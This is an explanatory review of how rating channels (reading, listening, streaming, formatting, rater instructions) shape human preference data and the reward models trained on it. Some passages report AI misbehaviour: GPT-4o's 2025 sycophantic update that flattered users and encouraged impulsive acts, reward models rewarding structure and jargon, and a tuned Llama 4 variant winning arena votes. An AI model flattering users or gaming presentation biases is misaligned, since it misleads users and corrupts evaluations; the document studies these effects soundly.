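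These judgements were about sequences of decisions, and the assumptions lead to different predictions only when a choice affects what can happen later. The researchers note that most RLHF for language models treats each answer as a single step, in which case the predictions are the same. Their results may be more relevant to AI agents that carry out long tasks, but the researchers did not test any.

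### Better measurement or manufactured agreement?

A more specific question can improve measurement by removing an ambiguity. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the points already earned or to whether the moves were wise, just as "helpful" could mean informative or comforting. But if a developer teaches raters a rule, their agreement may show only that they are following it. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to instruct and check annotators depends on their intended role. Teaching a rule makes sense if they are supposed to apply a policy, but not if they are supposed to represent users' tastes.

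The driving game has known point values, so the researchers could check whether closer agreement with an assumption produced better results. They trained a reward model on each group's choices and measured how well a driver guided by that model would play. In most cases, the driver played well more often when the researchers had influenced the choices. The main exception was the group that had learned to calculate partial return. Their choices fitted the assumption better than the control group's, but the resulting driver did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of partial return, which often cannot identify the point values from the choices alone.

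Chatbot answers have no such point values to check against. A developer who tells raters to favour short answers will probably get more consistent votes, but cannot tell from those votes whether users want short answers. The developer would learn more by asking people who never saw the instructions whether they prefer the trained model.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting preference data is a kind of survey research and should meet the same standards. They find that current practice falls short in defining what is measured and whose opinions are represented, and in combining and interpreting the answers. They also compare preference collection to content moderation, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. If the comparison holds, some of the agreement in preference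 data comes from the instructions.

D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents, not on an experiment. Booth also worked on the driving-game study. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data, so outsiders can do little to check how much instructions matter in practice.

Survey researchers have long compared answers to the same question given by phone, on paper and on screen. People tend to admit more embarrassing behaviour on paper or on screen than to an interviewer on the phone. They also tend to favour the last options in a list they hear and the first options in a list they see. Most AI ratings come from forms on a screen, but when a voice assistant asks for feedback aloud, people could be less candid and favour the last options they hear.

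### Waiting for an answer and watching it appear

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. An accidental experiment on Compar:IA suggests that streaming has a large effect on votes. In March 2026 the site began reusing stored answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly chose between generating a new answer and showing a stored one. New answers took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish, while stored ones took 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to read along.

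Stored answers, which appeared almost at once, won only 22% of decisive votes against new ones, which were streamed. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 265 individual texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, so differences in wording don't explain it. On average, the same text won 57% of those votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared almost at once. When it appeared at once, voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

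This difference is far larger than any associated with bold text or headings. It is also the opposite of what the site's designers expected, since they thought faster answers might seem more reliable. Some of the difference comes from the contrast with an answer that is still being written. From a base of 5.6%, a stored answer's chance of getting a thumbs-up fell by 3.0 percentage points beside a streamed answer and by 1.4 points beside another stored one. Much of the effect on votes should therefore cancel if every answer appeared in the same way. The result may not apply to more varied questions, because ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the experiment.

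Streamed answers did not win more votes when they took longer. To measure the effect of delay, Chen and colleagues used busy periods at the companies running the models, when answers slowed for reasons unrelated to the user's question. They estimate that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. This casts doubt on Scale AI's suggestion that users take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, although the two sites have different users and models. Doubling the wait also lowered the share of users who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. This effect does not show up in votes when both answers are slow.

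A longer pause before a reply starts may make the reply seem more thoughtful. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each GPT-4o reply began streaming at a fixed speed. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were also slightly higher after 9 seconds than after 2, but trust did not differ significantly. Each person had their own conversation, so the groups did not rate identical replies.

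People may like pauses less when they are in live conversation with a virtual character. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest.

The speed at which text appears seems to have a small effect on ratings. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people fixed passages that appeared at different speeds, or in a scrambled or backwards order. People gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, and also found this speed the most comfortable. The style of display, including the scrambled and backwards versions, explained about 19% of the variation in comfort but only 2% in judged quality.

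People may vote for streamed answers because they are easier to follow, or because they seem to have taken more work. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which the same answer either streams at a readable pace or appears mostly in one burst at the end, and half the readers learn that software sets the pace. If streaming has a smaller advantage among those readers, people were probably rewarding the effort they thought went into the answer.

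## What happens when these ratings train or rank models?

Several experiments on written answers show that training on human ratings pushes a model towards whatever raters reward, including length, formatting and flattery. The effect of the channel is much less certain, because no one appears to have trained two otherwise identical models, one on ratings from readers and the other on ratings from listeners.

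### Which channel effects a reward model can learn

A typical reward model receives the text of the prompt and the answer, but no record of whether the rater read or heard them. A pleasant voice that raises every score equally doesn't change how the model ranks answers. But if listeners mark down answers that contain lists, the model can learn to do the same, because lists are visible in the text. It will then give answers with lists lower scores even when people will read them.

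Other interface effects can't be detected from an answer's text. On Compar:IA, for example, answers that streamed got more votes, but which answers streamed was random. A reward model trained on those votes couldn't predict the effect from the text, so it would treat it as noise. Rankings are more vulnerable to such effects because they score models rather than texts. If one company's servers always delivered answers in a single burst, its model could lose votes for that reason and look weaker than it is.

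Ratings are also only one influence on a finished model. Lambert describes three kinds of training: imitating example answers, learning from preferences, and practising tasks whose answers a program can check. He considers the preference stage largely about style, so channel effects should change a model's style more than its mathematical ability.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose votes reflect an answer's quality plus some weight on a presentation feature, such as the amount of bold text, and the reward model has learned both:

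reward = quality + 0.5 × feature

Across a model's possible answers to a prompt, quality and the feature are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The variance of the reward is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's reward about 1.97 above average. Quality supplies 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the variance, so it accounts for 80% of that gain:

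gain in quality = 0.8 × 1.97 ≈ 1.58

The other 20% comes from the feature, which counts at only half weight in the reward:

gain in feature = 0.2 × 1.97 / 0.5 ≈ 0.79

The chosen answers are much better than average, but they also contain much more bold text. Selecting on quality alone would raise quality by 1.77, so the effect of bold text on the ratings reduces the possible improvement by about a tenth.

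The cost grows if the feature varies more than quality does.

| Feature's weight | Feature's standard deviation | Gain in quality | Gain in feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since a model can add bold text more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

If readers give lists a weight of 0.5 and listeners give them a weight of −0.5, selecting on either group's votes would raise quality by 1.58, but the use of lists would rise by 0.79 with readers' votes and fall by 0.79 with listeners' votes. Two developers could start with the same model and the same pairs of answers, collect votes from different groups, and end up with models that differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in their use of lists.

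Reinforcement learning can push further than choosing among 16 answers. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, whose strength researchers call β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

In the example with equal standard deviations, this raises quality by 1/β and the feature by 0.5/β. With β at 0.5, the gains are 2 and 1. Halving β, which weakens the penalty, doubles both gains.

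Real answers won't follow these assumptions exactly. Length and quality are often related, and when they are, selecting for one also raises the other. Quality also has a limit on many questions, while a model can keep adding words after the answer is complete.

### Losing preferences to a fixed cut-off

Developers sometimes convert scores into wins and ties, treating any gap below a fixed size as a tie. A cut-off chosen for readers can work badly for listeners. When listeners in the study by Broukhim and colleagues declared a preference, the median gap between their scores was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers.

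A cut-off of 25 points turns more than half of the declared audio preferences into ties, because their median is below 25, but fewer than half of the text preferences. If the developer collects 1,000 declared preferences in each channel and discards the ties, more than 500 text preferences remain but fewer than 500 audio ones. A reward model trained on the combined data would then give more weight to readers' tastes than to listeners'.

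When raters in this study called a pair a tie, their scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 3.9 points for audio and 3.3 for text, so a listener who scored two answers 20 points apart probably had a preference. This weakens one argument for a high cut-off, that small gaps may only reflect imprecise use of the slider. Developers also don't need a cut-off if they ask raters which answer is better and use the reply directly.

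### Length in early reward models

Researchers had noticed for years that models wrote longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length alone. They trained small language models on three sets of preferences using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. On WebGPT, a set of human-rated answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

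To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, 2% of the increase in reward remained, compared with 27% on a set of conversations with artificially generated preferences and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the maximum length. The 2% figure is uncertain because the trained model wrote few answers as short as the original model's. A version kept closer to the original model gave 15%.

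Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with an ordinary reward model.

The judges may also have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the penalty for diverging from the original model discouraged repetition, so the length-trained model had to lengthen its answers with more description.

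### Formatting in reward models

A small amount of data can train a reward model to score answers higher for using a particular format. For *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs of answers identical apart from the formatting.

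| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold answer scores higher | Answer with list scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.7% with bold text | 88.0% | not tested |
| 0.7% with lists | not tested | 77.5% |

When the researchers trained language models with biased reward models, the language models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when a model repeatedly generated new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed set. Generating new answers gives the model more chances to learn what scores highly.

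The added pairs were much more one-sided than real votes because the formatted response won every time. The experiment shows that reward models pick up such patterns easily, but not how strong a bias they would learn from ordinary ratings.

The percentages in the table can also make a weak preference look strong. Suppose voters choose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference perfectly will score the bold version higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. That difference is small, but the bold version will score higher every time, so its win rate will be 100%. A win rate near 100% therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has exaggerated the voters' preference.

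The size of the score matters when training uses it directly, as in the best-of-16 example, where a bonus of 0.20 would rarely outweigh a large difference in quality. But Zhang and colleagues also used a method that trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring of five answers over the lowest-scoring. This method uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny bonus for bold text affects training as much as a large one would whenever it decides which answer ranks first or last.

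### Where reward models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. They used an AI model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping other qualities as similar as possible. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

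The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred structure too, so they and the models disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The models failed more clearly on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs, often choosing the technical or vague version when people did not. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

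The training data partly explains this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. As with arena votes, the better answers may simply have contained more structure and technical terms. A reward model that learned to treat jargon as a sign of expertise would then overrate answers rewritten to add jargon but no expertise.

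A reward model can in this way acquire a presentation bias that its raters did not have, so a bias in a trained model is weak evidence of a channel effect in the ratings. None of these experiments varied how the original raters saw the answers, so they can't show whether the screen, the layout or the content led raters to prefer structured answers.

Replacing people with AI judges would not necessarily avoid the problem. The three commercial models tested as judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

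### Removing one feature can strengthen another

Subtracting points for length is an obvious response to length bias, but it can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a current reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused these effects.

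The earlier example helps explain the shift to another feature. If the reward includes two independent features, each with a weight of 0.5, choosing the best of 16 answers raises quality by 1.44 and each feature by 0.72. Removing one feature from the reward increases the gain in quality to 1.58, but it also increases the gain in the other feature to 0.79, because the remaining feature now has more influence over which answer is chosen.

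Quality improves in that example, so the arithmetic doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The penalty may have been stronger than the original bias, or short answers may have left less room for qualifications and working towards the right answer. The experiment used one small model, so the size of the effect could differ in a commercial system.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference training. None reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. This matters for channel effects because a model corrected for one visible feature, such as length, could still score higher by using another feature that the same raters like.

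### Training on listeners' preferences

Cho and colleagues came closest to testing the channel directly. They trained two small open models, OLMo and Falcon, on 20,000 comparisons made by people who could only listen to the answers. They generated the pairs of answers with several AI models, using instructions that made some answers more suitable for speech than others. Seventy-one annotators heard both answers in full, in random order, before choosing one.

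They also gave the models written instructions and sample answers, either in place of training or combined with it. The instructions asked for simple, compact answers without lists. The table shows the average number of words per answer.

| Model | Original | Trained on listeners' choices | Given instructions and examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 211 | 175 | 109 | 96 |
| Falcon | 45 | 41 | 48 | 51 |

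In new comparisons, listeners preferred all of these versions to the originals. The versions that combined both methods won or tied 76.2% of comparisons on average. Training also seemed to improve on instructions alone. The combined version's win rate against the instructions-only version was 19.2 percentage points above its loss rate for OLMo, and 10 points above for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 prompts, so the Falcon result could easily be due to chance.

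Falcon's answers were already brief, and its most successful version wrote slightly more than the original in easier language, so listeners' preferences did not simply make answers shorter. In 37% of the cases where listeners preferred this version to the one with instructions alone, it had a better follow-up question, such as an offer to say more.

In comparisons with GPT-4, the trained Falcon sometimes took the same habit too far, skipping the user's request and going straight to a follow-up question. Listeners' choices may not be the only cause, since the sample answers also contained such offers. But this is the kind of failure we would expect if training rewarded a pleasant conversational feature separately from a useful answer.

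The study shows that training on listeners' choices can produce answers that listeners prefer. Cho and colleagues did not train a matching model on readers' judgements of the same pairs, so the study doesn't show that readers' choices would have produced a different model. Readers might also have preferred many of the simpler answers. A proper test would have readers and listeners judge the same 20,000 pairs, train one model on each group's choices, and have new readers and listeners compare the two models.

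The most direct successor, *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, doesn't fill this gap. The researchers translated the listeners' data into Japanese and added pairs that an AI model had scored for their suitability for speech. Another AI model then graded the trained system's written output from 1 to 5. Under its guidelines, accurate answers in a written style scored 3, and only answers in a spoken style could score 4 or 5.

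On a spoken-style test, the score rose from 2.91 to 2.97 with training alone, to 2.94 with only an instruction to speak naturally, and to 3.44 with both. On a written-style test, training lowered the score from 3.97 to 3.78, possibly because the model had adapted to speech. But the tests had only 34 and 36 questions, and no listeners judged the trained system's answers. The study shows that a model can learn a spoken style from this mixture of data, but not how much the listeners contributed.

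### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the failure to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

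The company had added this feedback as an extra reward signal, along with changes to memory and newer data. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing too readily). It also says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives flattery a weight of −0.2 and the thumbs data gives it +0.5. If the main signal supplies 80% of the reward, the overall weight is

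0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

and training slightly discourages flattery. If its share falls to 60%, the overall weight becomes +0.08, and training encourages flattery. Neither signal has changed, but the model now moves in the opposite direction.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the sycophantic model. It did well on standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it could have the same blind spot as the training data. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to follow the users' positive response.

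The case is good evidence that user ratings can favour a model its developer later judges to be harmful, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs buttons. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed. The new model's responses also differed in content, so the ratings reflected what it wrote as well as how users gave feedback.

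The interface could still have contributed. A button under each answer prompts users to react before they have acted on the advice. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Having the same users rate the same answers immediately and again a week later would show whether asking immediately had favoured flattery.

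### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The same month, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version was customised for voters, but the one the public could download was not. In the statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of its contests.

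According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model's answers in those contests were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Neowin reported that the unmodified model ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it. AiNews lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among those rivals, and quotes Meta as saying it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality".

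The difference between the two versions shows that customisation can greatly improve a model's ranking without a comparable improvement in the model people can download. It doesn't show that formatting or emoticons caused the difference, because the versions also differed in tone and wording, and perhaps in how well they answered. LMArena's analysis found that emoji gave almost no advantage on average, so although they were the most noticeable feature, they may not have won many votes.

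The case also doesn't show that Meta trained the model on arena votes. A developer can get a similar result by building several versions and entering the one people like best, which is the best-of-16 example applied to whole models. Meta said it often explores multiple variants, but we can't tell from this how it chose the one it entered.

Arena now requires companies to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to publish. If the models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. This rule prevents a company from using a different version's score, but the company can still release the version it tuned to win votes.

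## How can channel effects be measured and reduced?

Researchers can measure a channel effect by randomly assigning people to read or hear the same answers, then checking whether readers and listeners disagree more than two groups of readers do. Reducing the effect is harder, because most proposed remedies have not been tested directly and some channel effects are preferences that a developer should keep.

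### A study that isolates the channel

To test whether speech changes which of two answers people choose, a developer could build on the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, which used identical words, random assignment and a balanced order of answers. A better version would have two groups of readers and two groups of listeners, with about nine people in each group rating every pair.

If two groups in the same channel pick the same winner on 65% of prompts, and readers and listeners do so on only 55%, the channel explains the extra 10 points of disagreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about

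(2.8 / 0.10)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 372 prompts

This treats the two rates as independent. The raters would cost about $4,800 at the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid. The original study had 100 prompts, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

Perhaps a quarter of the pairs should include a planted error, as in the experiments by Anderl and colleagues. These pairs have a right choice, so researchers can count how often each group makes it. Without them, they can't tell whether listeners have different tastes from readers or are missing mistakes.

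Every group should use the same rating form, since the listeners' extra slider for sound quality may have affected their scores. Any earlier conversation should come through the same channel as the answers. Testing several voices would show whether the result depends on a particular voice. When Broukhim and colleagues added voices in a follow-up, they transcribed every recording to check that the words had stayed the same.

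Researchers could also have each person read some pairs and hear others, so that harsher raters in one group would not skew the comparison between channels. Broukhim and colleagues instead assigned each person to one channel so that experience with one would not influence judgements in the other. Either design is defensible as long as nobody judges the same pair twice.

### Letting the effect differ between prompts

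The analysis should estimate a separate change for each prompt as well as the average change:

gap = prompt's usual gap + listening × (average change + prompt's own change) + rater's habit + noise

Here "gap" is one person's score for answer A minus their score for answer B, and "listening" is 1 for listeners and 0 for readers.

Suppose listening moves the gap 13 points towards A on half the prompts and 13 points towards B on the other half. The average change is zero, so an analysis of only the average would find no effect. But the winner would change in about half of the pairs that readers had separated by less than 13 points. The results from Broukhim and colleagues look similar, with an average change of 1.7 points and a spread of 13.

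Leaving out the prompt's own change also makes the average look too certain. With a spread of 13 and only 10 prompts, the standard error of the average is at least 13 / √10, or about 4 points. Only adding prompts can lower that minimum, however many people rate each pair.

The fuller analysis is also more cautious about extreme results. Chance adds a spread of roughly 14 points to the measured changes, so less than half of their variance is real:

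13² / (13² + 14²) ≈ 0.46

The measured change for the fish prompt was 67 points, but if the true changes follow a bell curve, the best estimate is about 31. An outlier as large as 67 points is some reason to doubt the bell curve. Still, researchers who pick out the prompts with the most striking changes should expect most of those changes to be smaller when they repeat the study.

### How many raters each answer needs

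The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several ratings will be. If r is the single-rater ICC and n is the number of raters, then

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Broukhim and colleagues found a single-rater ICC of 0.312 for audio and 0.241 for text. For nine raters, this gives

audio: 9 × 0.312 / (1 + 8 × 0.312) ≈ 0.80

text: 9 × 0.241 / (1 + 8 × 0.241) ≈ 0.74

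The table includes the pay for each pair of answers, based on $12 an hour and 136 seconds per pair for listening or 79 for reading. It excludes the recruitment site's fees.

| Raters | Reliability, audio | Reliability, text | Pay per pair, audio | Pay per pair, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | $0.45 | $0.26 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 | $1.36 | $0.79 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 | $4.08 | $2.37 |
| 13 | 0.86 | 0.80 | $5.89 | $3.42 |

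Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes nine listeners or 13 readers. Each listener needs 72% more time than a reader, but because fewer listeners are needed, equally reliable ratings take only about 19% more total rater time in audio than in text. The 19% figure may not hold up, because the difference between the audio and text ICCs could be due to chance (p = .094).

Cho and colleagues collected nine ratings per comparison from listeners. Doing the same for 20,000 comparisons would cost about $82,000, compared with $9,000 for one rating each. A developer training a reward model may do better to collect single ratings on more pairs, because training averages out noise across pairs. Repeated ratings are more useful for measuring how the channel affects particular answers.

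The number of raters needed also varies, so nine won't always be right. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, uses the same formula and suggests that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough. Many more are needed when two answers are hard to tell apart. On the 30 prompts where readers' single-rater ICC was only about 0.09, a reliability of 0.80 would take more than 40 readers.

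The best number of raters also depends on the method of analysis. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for raters' behaviour across items raised this number from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another. However, adding more raters does not remove a shift that they all share.

### Collecting ratings in the product's channel

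The simplest way to reduce channel effects for a voice assistant is to have raters listen to its answers. Listeners preferred the models that Cho and colleagues trained this way, but training on readers' choices might have worked just as well.

A developer who can't have people listen to every response should probably start with prompts that depend on earlier conversation. Broukhim and colleagues found that 40 of their 100 prompts made sense only with the previous turn. The winner changed between reading and listening on 68% of these, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Two groups of readers would probably disagree on 25% to 40% of prompts, so the self-contained prompts show little sign that the channel changed the winner. But the listeners' switch from reading to audio may have caused some of the reversals on the context-dependent prompts.

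Developers who convert scores into wins and ties need a separate cut-off for each channel, because listeners score answers closer together than readers do. One cut-off for all speech may still be too crude, since the median gap between scores on the same 30 prompts was 16 points with one synthetic voice and 27 with another. No one has yet tested whether separate cut-offs lead to a better trained model.

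For audio, Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores instead of choices, partly because an analyst can correct scores for the second answer's advantage. A ranking formula can make a similar correction to choices on average, as Arena does for the advantage of the answer on the left. Developers can also collect both scores and choices, which makes a cut-off unnecessary.

Corrections like these depend on knowing what each rater saw or heard. A useful record would include the voice and its speed, the order of the answers, whether the formatting was visible, and whether the text streamed. Researchers could measure the effect of streaming on Compar:IA ratings only because they could tell which answers were stored copies.

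Such records can also help identify a poor voice. Listeners rated the sound of Serena, one of the follow-up voices, 18.5 points below the original, and they agreed less about the answers it read (single-rater ICC of 0.154, versus 0.285 for the original voice on the same prompts). Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 22 listeners with Serena and about 10 with the original, by the Spearman–Brown formula. These estimates are rough because only 17 people heard Serena, but changing the voice could be much cheaper than doubling the number of raters.

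### Using AI ratings to save human ones

AI ratings can help decide which pairs need more human raters. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, human raters tended to agree when GPT-4o gave the two answers in a pair very different scores, though the rank correlation was modest (0.23 for audio and 0.38 for text). The researchers propose using two raters instead of three when the AI's scores differ by more than 9 points for audio or 23 for text.

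This saves a third of the ratings on pairs with wide gaps. But those pairs are only about a fifth of the total, so the overall saving is about 7%.

Even three raters may be too few. The researchers tested small panels by checking whether they picked the same winner as the full group of eight to ten, but the full group included the panel's members, so some agreement was inevitable. On 30 difficult prompts, separate halves of a group agreed only about 55% of the time, which casts doubt on whether three people can reliably identify the winner.

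AI judges may also clearly prefer one output for the wrong reason. Most of the judges Soumik tested strongly favoured markdown, so a pair that differs mainly in formatting could get fewer human raters when it needs more.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a safer method. An AI rates every answer, people rate a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to correct the AI's average. If the AI scores the sampled answers 10 points higher on average than people do, the researcher lowers the estimate for the whole set by 10. The corrected average is valid even when the AI is a poor judge, because the researcher controls which answers people rate.

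A better AI judge reduces the number of human reviews needed. Suppose a study would normally need 200 human reviews, and the AI's scores account for 70% of the variance in people's scores. According to Kim, 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings would give the same precision. Even with more AI ratings, the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60, human reviews.

The saving would be smaller for the answers that Broukhim and colleagues used. GPT-4o's scores correlated at about 0.70 with people's average scores in both channels, which accounts for 49% of the variance, so a developer would still need at least 51% of the human panels. With Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose correlation for text was 0.475, the minimum would be 77%.

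Kim also tested giving more human reviews to the kinds of answer that an AI predicts badly. This reduced the total number of reviews by up to 12.9% when the AI's accuracy varied widely between kinds of answer, but by only about 2% when it varied less.

Each channel needs its own human sample, because AI judges raised their scores for spoken answers by different amounts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found systematic differences between AI and human raters, and warns that a scale that works for people may not measure the same thing when an AI uses it. For developers who want to replace annotators altogether, *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends testing the AI on at least 100 items. It would make sense to run that test separately for text and speech.

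The evidence for AI help is stronger in fact-checking, where there is a right answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human judgements of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human ratings for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

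Giving the raters search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. The benefit of the search results and quotations disappeared as raters gained practice, so a developer would need to keep checking that they help.

### Training raters and changing what they see

Training can change ratings, but there is little evidence that it reduces channel effects. In *MedMeta* (2026), a test of AI-written conclusions from medical studies, raters first practised on examples with correct scores and explanations. This helps people apply a scoring guide in the same way, but it may not make them less sensitive to a voice or a layout.

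Most randomized tests of rater training use tasks unlike rating a chatbot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that lessons from one driving game carried over only partly to another game. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video about what an AI agent could do significantly changed people's preferences about its behaviour. So even brief training can influence ratings, though it may not bring them closer to what users want.

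Removing unreliable raters has a similar risk. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those changes may be improvements, but a filter with such a large effect can also change whose opinions the data represent.

There is better evidence for breaking answers into separate claims. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lists each answer's claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers, while keeping the full text available. In their experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with this interface and five with an ordinary one. They chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them (p = .029), and took an average of 18 seconds longer with the claims.

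Adding raters would be a more expensive way to get a similar improvement. If each person is right 61.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three would be right about 67% of the time. That is close to the accuracy of one person using the claims, but it takes two extra raters instead of 18 extra seconds.

However, "correct" here means the answer that earlier raters preferred in a public dataset. Those raters read ordinary text, so the standard includes any bias caused by that presentation. The test pairs were also similar in length, so the test could show little about whether the interface reduces length bias. Shi and colleagues say the interface is not suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that it could distract people from the overall impression.

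*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) shows raters whole answers and asks them to highlight what they liked and disliked before choosing between them. A developer could use the highlights to see whether a rater chose an answer because of a fact or a friendly opening line.

The most direct way to stop formatting from influencing raters is to remove it before they see the answers. Soumik's two-person test is too small to show how much this changes human votes, and it did not change the length of the answers. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, found that length had more influence than markdown.

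A further step is to rewrite both answers in the same style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had no human raters, this reduced but did not eliminate AI judges' tendency to favour their own answers. Unlike deleting bold text, rewriting can change the content that people are supposed to judge.

### When to match the channel and when to neutralise it

The main objection to these remedies is that they can also remove something users value. Removing headings may make votes less biased, but it also makes a long answer harder to use. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that style control has the same problem.

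Whether an output is a suitable length, easy to follow and pleasant depends on the channel, so raters should judge these qualities in the channel where the product will be used. For qualities that don't depend on the channel, such as accuracy or whether a story covers the six months the user asked for, the developer should keep the channel from affecting the ratings. This means choosing the conditions in which raters make the fewest mistakes, even if those conditions are nothing like the product. For example, the facts in a voice assistant's answers are best checked by people who can read the answers and look up the sources.

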